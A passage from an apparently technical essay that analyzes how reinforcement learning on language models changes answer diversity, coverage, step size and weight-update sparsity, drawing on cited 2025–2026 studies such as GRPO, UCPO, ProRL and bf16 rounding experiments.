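where c is the sum of the squared shares among the correct responses plus the same sum among the wrong ones. Late in training c is nearly constant, and the gap 1 − V shrinks like 1/(ct). Halving the errors takes about twice as much training. In the five-output example, reaching 99.93% accuracy takes more than 20 times as long as reaching 97.4%.

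The log-ratio between two correct answers changes in proportion to this gap. Changes of size 1/t add up to a total that grows like log t, so the drift becomes very slow but never stops. In the example, the ratio of output 2 to output 3 eventually grows like t to the power 2/3, so training for a thousand times as long would multiply it by about 100.

The slow convergence also means that small gradient steps don't meet the theorem's condition that the refitting errors have a finite sum. The error after a small step is the policy's remaining distance from its filtered version, which is about −ln V, or roughly 1/(ct), so the total error grows roughly in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite limit.

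Real training runs stop long before the limit, which can keep the policy close to the one nearest the base model. In the table, the excess reverse KL is 0.03 nats at 87.7% accuracy and still below 0.15 at 97.4%. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make a similar assumption in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They use the penalized objective to analyze training that may have no penalty, arguing that models start at the base policy and rarely train to convergence.

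How well early stopping works depends on the prompt. Suppose the base model were right only 10% of the time, with the same proportions among its correct answers and the rest divided equally between the two wrong outputs. The correct answers would reach the shares 0.06, 0.69 and 0.24 at 80.5% accuracy instead of 97.4%. The policy has to move further on hard prompts, and the imbalance grows as it moves.

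The number of wrong responses matters even more. If the half of the probability on wrong outputs were spread over a very large number of them instead of two, each wrong logit would hardly fall, and almost all the improvement would come from raising the correct logits. At 97.4% accuracy, output 2 would have 94% of the correct probability, and the reverse KL would be 1.14 nats, twice the minimum. A language model can write an enormous number of wrong responses, but whether it behaves like this example depends on how much lowering the probability of one wrong response also lowers the others.

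### Random samples

The analysis so far has assumed the exact gradient, but training estimates it from a few samples. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study the effect of this sampling in GRPO without a KL penalty. They derive the same drift for groups of K samples. The expected change in the log-ratio per update is ηA⁺K(π1 − π2), where η is the step size and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response.

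They conclude that the collapse accelerates as the gap between the two answers widens, but they treat A⁺ as a constant. In a large GRPO group, A⁺ equals √[(1 − V)/V], where V is the success rate, so it falls from 1 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 99%. The drift therefore slows near full accuracy, though less sharply than in the exact calculation.

Sampling also breaks ties between correct answers. If several start with equal probability, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but in a finite batch one usually appears more often than the others by chance. The update gives that answer a lead, which later updates enlarge. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this with a small softmax policy that had three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equal, training with GRPO collapsed onto one of them at random.

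The paper compares this to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a colored ball, puts it back and adds another of the same color, but the comparison understates the effect. In the standard urn, each color grows in proportion to its current share, and the mix settles at random proportions in which no color disappears. Under the softmax gradient, a correct response's weight grows with the square of its current value, so the correct response with the most weight increases its lead over the others.

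Rare correct answers have a further disadvantage because the optimizer can only reinforce what the model samples. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with probability 0.1% appears in about one group in 125. In the groups without it, other correct answers continue to become more likely relative to it. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible. The rare answer's probability never reaches zero, but the model would have to sample it unusually often for a long time for it to recover.

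### Shared weights

A real network has no separate logit for each response. If it did, the calculation would hardly apply, because any particular long response is so improbable that the model would almost never write it twice. Reinforcing one response matters because it also raises the probability of similar ones through shared weights. Lochab and colleagues therefore let each "response" in their theory stand for a group of solutions that use the same strategy.

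Which strategy gains probability can depend on how responses are grouped. Suppose the model uses one strategy 40% of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and another 10% of the time, always in the same words. If each wording has its own free logit, the second strategy gains on the first, because each wording of the first has a probability of only 0.4%. If all 100 wordings shared one logit, the first strategy would gain on the second instead. We therefore can't use free-logit dynamics to predict which answers a language model will come to favor until we know which responses it treats as alike.

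Because prompts share the same weights, training on one prompt can also change the answers to others. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this by first fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. After GRPO on A questions alone, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets contained the same questions. The same happened with three other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The model generated all the training data for the GRPO stage itself, but this did not protect its performance on B questions. The researchers built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

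Another of their experiments comes close to testing amplification between equally good behaviors. They trained the model to mix three personas, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026, in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. They then ran GRPO only on questions marked 2025, which the second and third personas answer equally well. If each persona were always right or always wrong, the formula predicts that the ratio of the second to the third would grow from 3:1 to 21:1 by the time accuracy reached 97%. The model did still perform badly on 2026 questions after training, but the evaluation always took its most probable output, so an unchanged ratio of 3:1 would have given much the same result.

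*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyzes how a preference can spread across problems. In its analysis, each problem has its own logits, and all the problems share a vector that favors some answer labels over others. A slight bias in the shared vector feeds back through all the problems at once. The paper studies training without an answer checker to supply the reward. A verified reward may limit such a bias where it leads to errors, but it would have no effect on the bias among equally correct answers.

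Dymetman also ran the three-symbol example without the restriction on the last symbol, so that the policy could represent the filtered model. With a weak KL penalty, the best policy is then close to the filtered model. But exact gradient ascent from the base model collapsed onto very few sequences, because the steep early gain in accuracy drove the policy there before the penalty had much influence. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

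### Graded rewards and coverage collapse

With 1-or-0 rewards on a single prompt, the imbalance never lowers the success rate. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with graded rewards, the probability of the best response can fall almost to zero while the average reward rises at every step. They call this coverage collapse, where "coverage" means the total probability of the best responses, not the variety among them.

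Gradient ascent can at first favor a second-best response over the best one. Suppose three responses earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the average reward is 0.74. The logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052, and that of the second-best at 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The second-best response gains on the best one because the model samples it three times as often. Once the bad response is nearly gone, the average reward is above 0.9 and the advantage of the second-best response turns negative. The best response can then recover, but if it has become rare by then, its logit rises very slowly.

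The theorem covers a single prompt, with one free logit per response and exact gradients, so noise and shared weights play no part. The base model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six, so sampling from it would find one within six attempts on average. Even so, Huang and colleagues construct rewards for which the number of training steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A KL penalty toward the base model does not remove the problem, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get that close to the maximum.

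This is a worst case for a specially built problem, and the theorem does not show how often real rewards resemble the reward in that problem. It cannot happen on a single prompt with a 1-or-0 reward, because the average reward equals the probability of a best response. Over many prompts, however, the average success rate can rise while the success rate on some prompts falls.

### Repeated attempts on the same problem

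Researchers usually look for lost variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with success rate V, the expected value is 1 − (1 − V)^k. This doesn't depend on the proportions among correct answers, so a model can end up solving a problem in only one way without lowering its expected pass@k, if V stays the same. Expected pass@k falls only if the success rate falls on some problems.

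Concentrating on one strategy could lower pass@64 while average accuracy rises, if some problems need a different strategy. Suppose the model almost stops using the method that works on a hard problem, and its success rate there falls from 5% to 0.1%. Its pass@1 on that problem drops by only 4.9 points, but its pass@64 drops from 96% to 6%. Gains on other problems could more than offset the small drop in pass@1, so average accuracy could still rise.

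Dymetman cites three papers in which pass@1 improved after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while pass@k at large k declined, sometimes to below the base model's level. One of them is the 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

Lochab and colleagues tested whether a more even balance helps. Their method, UCPO, changes GRPO to give the rarer correct responses in a group a larger share of the update. They trained three models on 10,000 competition-style math problems with β = 0 and averaged the results over five math benchmarks.

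| Model | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@64 | UCPO: pass@1 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 hardly changed for the two larger models. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to only four of the 30 problems. On average, the share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

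The connection between the two improvements is less clear. Another method, which adds an entropy bonus to the advantage, also beat GRPO's pass@64 on all three models, but its equation score was no higher than GRPO's (0.181). A third method, which scales down updates from prompts the model already answers well, gained 1.5 to 3.2 points in pass@64. It also had lower pass@1 than GRPO every time, so it may simply have trained the models less.

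These results don't show that GRPO moved the models away from the base model's proportions. The table has no row for the models before training, and UCPO is designed to equalize the shares of correct answers, which may not be equal in the base model. A method could improve pass@64 by making the model more varied than it was before training.

In results from Nicolicioiu and colleagues, GRPO preserved a good deal of variety. They compared it with on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution. On four sets of science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 71.9% with one attempt and 83.6% with 16 after GRPO, compared with 72.7% and 78.7% after self-distillation. Olmo 3 7B scored 62.0% and 84.0% after GRPO, compared with 69.1% and 75.5% after self-distillation. The models trained with GRPO thus still gained about 12 and 22 points from the extra attempts.

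The paper explains the difference by comparing what each method would produce if it optimized its objective perfectly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep the base model's ratios among equally correct answers, so any change in those ratios comes from how the objective is optimized. Self-distillation favors responses that resemble the sampled solution, which is usually a common one, so even its optimum can be less varied than the base model.

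Nicolicioiu and colleagues also built a task to show why losing variety can matter later. Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through graphs with two targets and several routes, some shorter than others. In a harder test, they cut the routes to one of the targets. The self-distilled model had learned only the easy routes and failed this test completely. GRPO models did better, and adding a reward for taking different routes within a group improved them further. All of these runs had a KL penalty, so we can't tell from them how much variety GRPO would have kept without one.

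Token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, is a poor substitute for such tests because a model can vary its wording widely while always using the same method. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but solved fewer problems in 16 attempts.

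## Limits on each update and on what the model can discover

Gradient ascent can eventually move a model far from its base, but a training run stops partway. Even without a KL penalty, optimizers take small steps, many prompts produce little or no gradient, and a model can't reinforce an answer that it never samples. These limits restrict movement away from the current policy, but whether they keep the model near its base depends on how the updates accumulate.

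### The size of one step

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that reinforcement learning keeps every update on a KL "leash", with or without a penalty. Their Proposition 3.1 treats an update as fitting the policy to a target q, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective for a chosen reference policy. If π⁺ is the policy that minimizes KL(q || π⁺), then for a small update

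KL(π⁺ || π) ≤ (1 + o(1)) KL(q || π),

where π is the policy before the update and o(1) is an error that vanishes as q approaches π. In KL, the step is therefore no longer than the distance to its target.

When the reference is the current policy, β only sets the step size and does not tie the model to its base. With a 1-or-0 reward and a success rate V, the target policy is about V(1 − V)/(2β²) nats from the current policy. At β = 100 and V = 0.5, that is 0.0000125 nats.

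The proof does not assume that the target comes from a reward, so the inequality also covers a small SFT update toward any nearby distribution. On-policy training finds nearby targets easily by reweighting the current policy. The distribution of another model's responses may be far from the current policy, but an optimizer can also approach it in small steps.

Proposition 3.2 turns the KL of a step into a limit on the weight change Δ. For small changes, KL(π⁺ || π) is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the policy's Fisher information matrix. If the KL is at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then

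‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √(2K/μ) (1 + o(1)).

For K = 0.00001, the limit is 0.0045 if μ = 1 and 4.5 if μ is one millionth. Zhu and colleagues do not measure μ because they think measuring curvature directly takes too much computation in large reasoning models. A network with billions of weights probably has many directions in which the weights can move with little effect on its outputs, so a small KL alone doesn't guarantee a small weight change.

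### What clipping limits

Zhu and colleagues set β = 0 in most of their runs, and for that case they derive a limit on the KL of each update from clipping. If the ratio ρ between the new and old probability of every token stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, each token adds at most about ε to the KL, and only an amount of order ε² for small steps. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the expansion that explains the ε² estimate. Near ρ = 1, the KL per token is about ½E[(ρ − 1)²], because the first-order term, the average of ρ − 1, is zero when both sets of probabilities sum to one.

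With ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.02 nats per token, or 80 nats for a response of 4,000 tokens, which is too loose to explain why trained models stay close to the base model. Zhu and colleagues also used a learning rate of one millionth, which probably did more to keep their steps small.

Clipping doesn't keep the ratios within the interval either. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes how it acts only after a ratio has left the interval. The step that took the ratio outside may already have moved it too far, and updates for other tokens can push it farther because they change the same weights. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also concludes that PPO cannot enforce a strict trust region, a zone around the old policy that the new one may not leave.

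Clipping also checks only the tokens that the model sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so clipping at ε = 0.2 does nothing. But the other tokens' combined probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, and the KL at that position is at least 0.43 nats, more than 20 times the 0.02 above. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the interval, although its probability has risen by less than one percentage point.

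Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens most, and it may slow the learning of new behavior more than it limits how far the model moves overall. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of divergence, and training was faster and more stable than with GRPO. The best variant Cai and colleagues tested, which also weights each ratio by the token's probability, beat GRPO by up to 50% on math benchmarks.

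### How the steps add up

Steps with a small KL can still add up to a large total KL if they point in the same direction. In the quadratic approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance from the starting point. If T steps, each with KL K, all point in the same direction, the distance is T times that of one step and the total KL is T²K. If the steps are uncorrelated, as in a random walk, the total is only about TK. For K = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, this gives 10 nats for aligned steps, though the approximation is rough at that size, and 0.01 nats for uncorrelated ones.

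Real updates combine a consistent push from the reward with sampling noise. If the consistent part makes up a share s of ΔᵀFΔ at each step, the total KL divergence after T steps is sT²K + (1 − s)TK. Even when s is only 1%, the consistent part accounts for nine-tenths of the total, which is 0.11 nats.

Lowering the learning rate mostly reduces the noise. Halving it cuts the KL of each step to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps to make the same progress. The total KL from aligned steps, T²K, stays the same, while the total from uncorrelated steps halves. Training to a given accuracy with smaller steps therefore produces much the same model, with less noise along the way.

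Small steps do keep a model close to the base model if the developer stops after a fixed number of them. The main runs in *The Path Not Taken* lasted 150 to 320 training steps, with four gradient updates per step. When a model stays close because training is short, a longer run could take it farther.

### Prompts that produce no gradient

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled responses earn the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related result for the exact gradient. For a prompt x with expected reward V(x),

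‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ(x) σ(x)^(2/3).

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses, L is the response length, and γ(x) measures how strongly the weights can influence the logits. If σ(x) is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if the model answers the prompt wrong every time. The PPO gradient behaves the same way, since it equals the plain gradient at the start of each round.

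For a 1-or-0 reward, σ is small when the success rate p is close to 0 or 1. With eight responses per prompt, about 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers when p is 50%. That share falls to 8% when p is 99% and to 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Most of the learning therefore comes from prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

SFT has no such restriction, because its gradient stays large until the model fits the training responses. Razin and colleagues examined a text generation benchmark using the older language models GPT-2 and T5. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation, and reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after a short round of SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all the inputs.

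Prompts that produce no gradient don't drive the training, but their presence in a batch doesn't necessarily make the update smaller. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so a few informative prompts can produce a step of roughly normal size. GRPO has a similar effect within a prompt because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### One bit per response

Even a prompt with mixed results yields little information. A 1-or-0 reward carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 90% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. SFT, by contrast, provides a training signal for every token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a thousandth as much information per token as SFT when responses are thousands of tokens long.

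The company tested this idea with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The correction's rank determines how many parameters it has. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 responses each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits at one bit per response. A rank-1 correction to this model has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. In reinforcement learning, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, as expected. At the same rate, the 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

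*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling given such arguments, since a model may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. Reinforcement learning must work partly because selecting a behavior takes far less information than describing it. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of a million behaviors the base model already has.

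For the same reason, a small amount of information doesn't guarantee a small change in outputs. One bit could in principle switch a model between two very different ways of answering. Each reward also multiplies a gradient with one entry per trained weight, and the resulting update depends on the sampled text as well as the reward.

The bit count limits how much the model can learn about a task from the reward, but not how far the policy can move. The clearest evidence comes from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems with rewards assigned by a coin toss. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet one checkpoint's accuracy rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5% in four of eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from that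 stage of pretraining, the mean change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

### Answers the model never samples

If a correct answer has a probability of 0.00001, the chance that it appears at least once in 64,000 samples is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^64,000, or 47%. Drawing that many samples at 64 per visit would take 1,000 visits to the prompt. With ten visits, the chance is 0.6%.

This limit mostly blocks changes that have a large reverse KL. Raising one answer's probability from 0.00001 to 0.5, while scaling the others down in proportion, gives a reverse KL of about 5.1 nats. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 gives about 0.5 nats. On-policy sampling therefore tends to favor nearby solutions, but it doesn't favor the nearest of the solutions that the model does sample.

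*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case limit on what an on-policy learner can discover. The task is to guess a hidden string of H binary digits, and only the exact string earns a reward. Each failed attempt rules out just one string, so the learner's chance of seeing a reward in n attempts is at most n/2^H. For 40 digits and 5.3 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero had, that bound is about 1 in 200,000. No choice of learning rate or advantage estimate can help before the first success.

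Language models usually start out better than random guessing. If the base model gets each of 40 steps right 90% of the time, it completes all of them in 1.5% of attempts, which is enough to learn from. Because the same weights handle every prompt, success on easier prompts can also make rare answers to harder ones more likely. The limit on discovery, like the limits on step size, changes as the policy changes, so answers that were out of reach at the start may become reachable during training.

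### Questions gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked for this limit in trained models. They gave each model many attempts at each question, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted the question as solved if at least one answer was correct. The number of attempts was 256 for OLMo 2 1B and between 1,024 and 16,384 for the other models below. A "gained" question is one that only the trained model solved, and a "lost" question is one that only the starting model solved. The last two columns, calculated from those counts, give the gains as a share of the questions the starting model missed and the losses as a share of those it solved.

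| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of missed questions gained | Share of solved questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B v2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, so coverage fell. But the starting models had already solved most of the questions, which left few to gain. In four of the five rows, the trained model was at least as likely to solve a question its starting model had missed as to fail one its starting model had solved. The counts are therefore stronger evidence that coverage fell than that the models cannot discover new solutions.

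Training mainly made the model more reliable at producing answers the base model could already reach. On a hard graph-coloring task, the 1.5B base model succeeded 12% of the time with one attempt, compared with 96% for the first version of ProRL. Both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. In counting the legs of a list of animals, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.

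Some of the losses may be problems that the base model solved only by guessing. Answers to AIME, a math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. They also found that the trained models' final answers were less varied, which makes lucky guesses less likely. A trained model that fails all 8,192 attempts may also still be able to solve the problem, because a success rate of up to 0.037% is within the 95% confidence limit.

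ProRL's training included a KL penalty and periodic resets of its reference model, so it does not test KL-free training. A more relevant experiment compared SFT with DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty. Both methods trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, and each evaluation allowed 256 attempts per question. On OlympiadBench, DAPO gained 25 questions and lost 61, while SFT gained 49 and lost 25. On Minerva, another math benchmark, DAPO gained 12 and lost 34, while SFT gained 28 and lost 18. These results are consistent with SFT being able to teach solutions that the model rarely samples. They also mean that a model can stay within reach of the base model's samples and still lose some of the base model's abilities.

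### Older samples

Only the discovery limit depends entirely on the model writing its own training responses. The number of samples determines how rare an answer can be before training misses it. Step size depends on settings such as the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of updates, most of which SFT shares. Small steps are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in forgetting between RL and SFT, which persisted when Shenfeld and colleagues used overlapping learning rates.

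When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, an algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward gets a gradient of exactly zero from them, no matter which model wrote them. Without that subtraction, the gradient is zero only on average, and only if the responses were sampled from the current model.

Most reinforcement learning uses samples from a slightly older version of the model, but this does little harm. Zhu and colleagues show that freezing the sampling policy leaves the gradient unchanged at first and adds an error to the objective that grows only with the square of the weight change. This is consistent with the mild forgetting under Iterative-SFT, whose samples were up to an epoch old.

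Much older samples cause larger errors. An exact correction multiplies each response's contribution by the response's new probability divided by its old one, which equals the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the token ratios vary independently by about 1%, the ratio for a 4,000-token response typically varies by a factor of 1.9. At 5% per token, the factor is 24, so a few responses can dominate the update. Clipping the ratios reduces this noise but biases the gradient. Setlur and colleagues found that training directly on very old responses could make the reward collapse.

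In an extreme case of reuse, Mao and colleagues trained models for 500 updates on a fixed set of responses with fixed random rewards. One OLMo checkpoint, trained on responses that an earlier checkpoint had written, improved by 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. In the best run, its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. The earlier checkpoint never got above 9.5% with the same responses and rewards. How far a model moves when trained on old data therefore also depends on what it was already close to being able to do.

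Old samples can still help a model discover solutions if it doesn't have to imitate them. Setlur and colleagues collected one correct solution per hard problem by sampling the base model until it succeeded. Fine-tuning on these solutions before reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the model's answers, and pass@64 fell after about 100 further training iterations. Their alternative, PrefixRL, adds the beginning of a solution to the prompt and trains only on the model's own continuation. It reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, and the model also got better at the problems without the added text.

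## How many weights change, and where

How far a model's outputs move does not determine how many of its weights change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models with the checkpoints they started from. Reinforcement learning left most of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT changed nearly all of them. The researchers suggested that this might be why reinforcement learning preserves old skills better.

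### Released models before and after training

All the models in the study stored their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. To measure update sparsity, the researchers counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. By that count, ten models trained with seven methods had between 68.5% and 96.0% of their weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for models trained with SFT. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO.

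Most of the ten models are poor examples of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Six were trained with DPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO, which learn from fixed sets of better and worse responses. Three of the four on-policy models were trained with a KL penalty. The fourth was trained without one, using PRIME, which also scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and 77.0% of its weights stayed unchanged.

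The tolerance also inflates some of the figures. Neighboring bf16 values below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test misses some changes in small weights. The group repeated the count with a tolerance a thousand times stricter.

| Model and method | On-policy | KL penalty | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | yes | yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |
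| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | yes | yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | yes | no | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | no | yes | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | no | yes | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | no | yes | 96.0% | 71.8% |

On the strict count, the share of unchanged weights falls by 28 points for the PPO model and 24 points for the KTO model, but hardly changes for DeepSeekMath. Even so, more than half of each model's weights stayed exactly the same.

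The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices in similar proportions. Only the layer-normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, hardly changed. The rank of the updates, meaning the number of independent directions they contain, was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. Changes scattered over a fifth of a large matrix's entries will almost always have full rank, so this finding adds little to the count of changed weights.

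Next, the group tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered to the training. They recorded which weights a full run had changed, froze all the others, and trained again from the same starting model with the same data and settings. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3%.

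The two versions also ended with matching values for 90.5% of their weights with PRIME and 94.0% with DPO. Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights are the ones the full run had not changed. If the frozen share was about as large as in the released models, only about three-fifths of the trainable weights matched for PRIME and two-thirds for DPO. The accuracy scores are better evidence that the model could learn the task without changing the frozen weights, but the researchers needed a full run to find out which weights to freeze.

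Separate runs tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. In a DPO model and a PRIME model trained on different data, 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, against 23.0% expected by chance.

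### The KL penalty and the source of the data

Removing the KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct with GRPO. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, and without it, 68.8% did. Capping the length of the gradient, another common way to prevent large updates, also made little difference.

The source of the training data seemed to matter far more. SFT on correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. When models had not first gone through SFT on similar data, the DPO responses were unlike their own, and DPO left only about 7% of their weights unchanged. The group concluded that weights change little when a model trains on text it was already likely to write.

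One result in the same set conflicts with that conclusion. RAFT++ alternates between sampling and fine-tuning, so its data is fresher than data from a single round of sampling. It should have changed fewer weights, but it left only 69.4% unchanged. Several of these comparisons also rely on public checkpoints, whose learning rates and training lengths the group could not control.

### Updates too small for bf16

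A bf16 number uses one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. This gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000001 to a weight of that size is less than a hundredth of the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value.

If the optimizer works directly on bf16 weights, it loses every such update, even if a thousand in a row point the same way. Most training software avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, where neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart. The optimizer adds its updates to the master copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bf16. After about 60 updates in the same direction, the master value passes the midpoint between two bf16 values, and the rounded weight changes. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer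 Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training without a master copy needs larger learning rates to make up for the lost updates.

To check whether rounding explained the sparsity, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. Every method they tried, including SFT, produced full-rank updates.

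*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared both formats within the same run, tracking the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B under five reinforcement learning setups. From one update to the next, only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights changed, but more than 99% of the float32 master weights did. Rounding the same master weights to fp16, which has three more bits of precision than bf16, raised the share that changed to 2.4%, while rounding them to the much coarser fp8 lowered it to 0.07%.

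Mukherjee and colleagues described about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run as untouched throughout training, as if they had never received a gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gradients in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same, even though about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient.

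Their explanation starts from the size of an Adam update, which is usually close to the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. To change a bf16 weight in a single step, an update must be at least roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update can do this only for weights smaller than about 0.0008, and most weights in a language model are larger. Even if every update were ten times the learning rate, the worst case for Adam's default settings, by this reasoning 95% to 98% of the weights would not change in a given step.

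The learning rate therefore mainly determines how many weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky could not raise it much, because training became unstable above about 0.000005. SFT stays stable at higher rates, and developers commonly use them.

### What Zhu and colleagues think rounding reveals

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding hides small updates, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they regard the sparsity as a symptom of a bias in reinforcement learning toward certain parts of the network. On their account, the pretrained model determines where the larger and smaller updates occur, and bf16 makes this pattern visible by hiding the smaller ones.

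A recount of the unchanged weights used a tolerance proportional to each weight's size, which for bf16 amounts to an exact comparison. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 18.8%. The 36% comes from the second version of ProRL, which trained for more than 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the unchanged share falls as training goes on, so a long run may change most of the weights. In one comparison, SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and reached similar math performance, but SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

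The team found that training changed many of the same weights in five models that started from the same checkpoint but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix from one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

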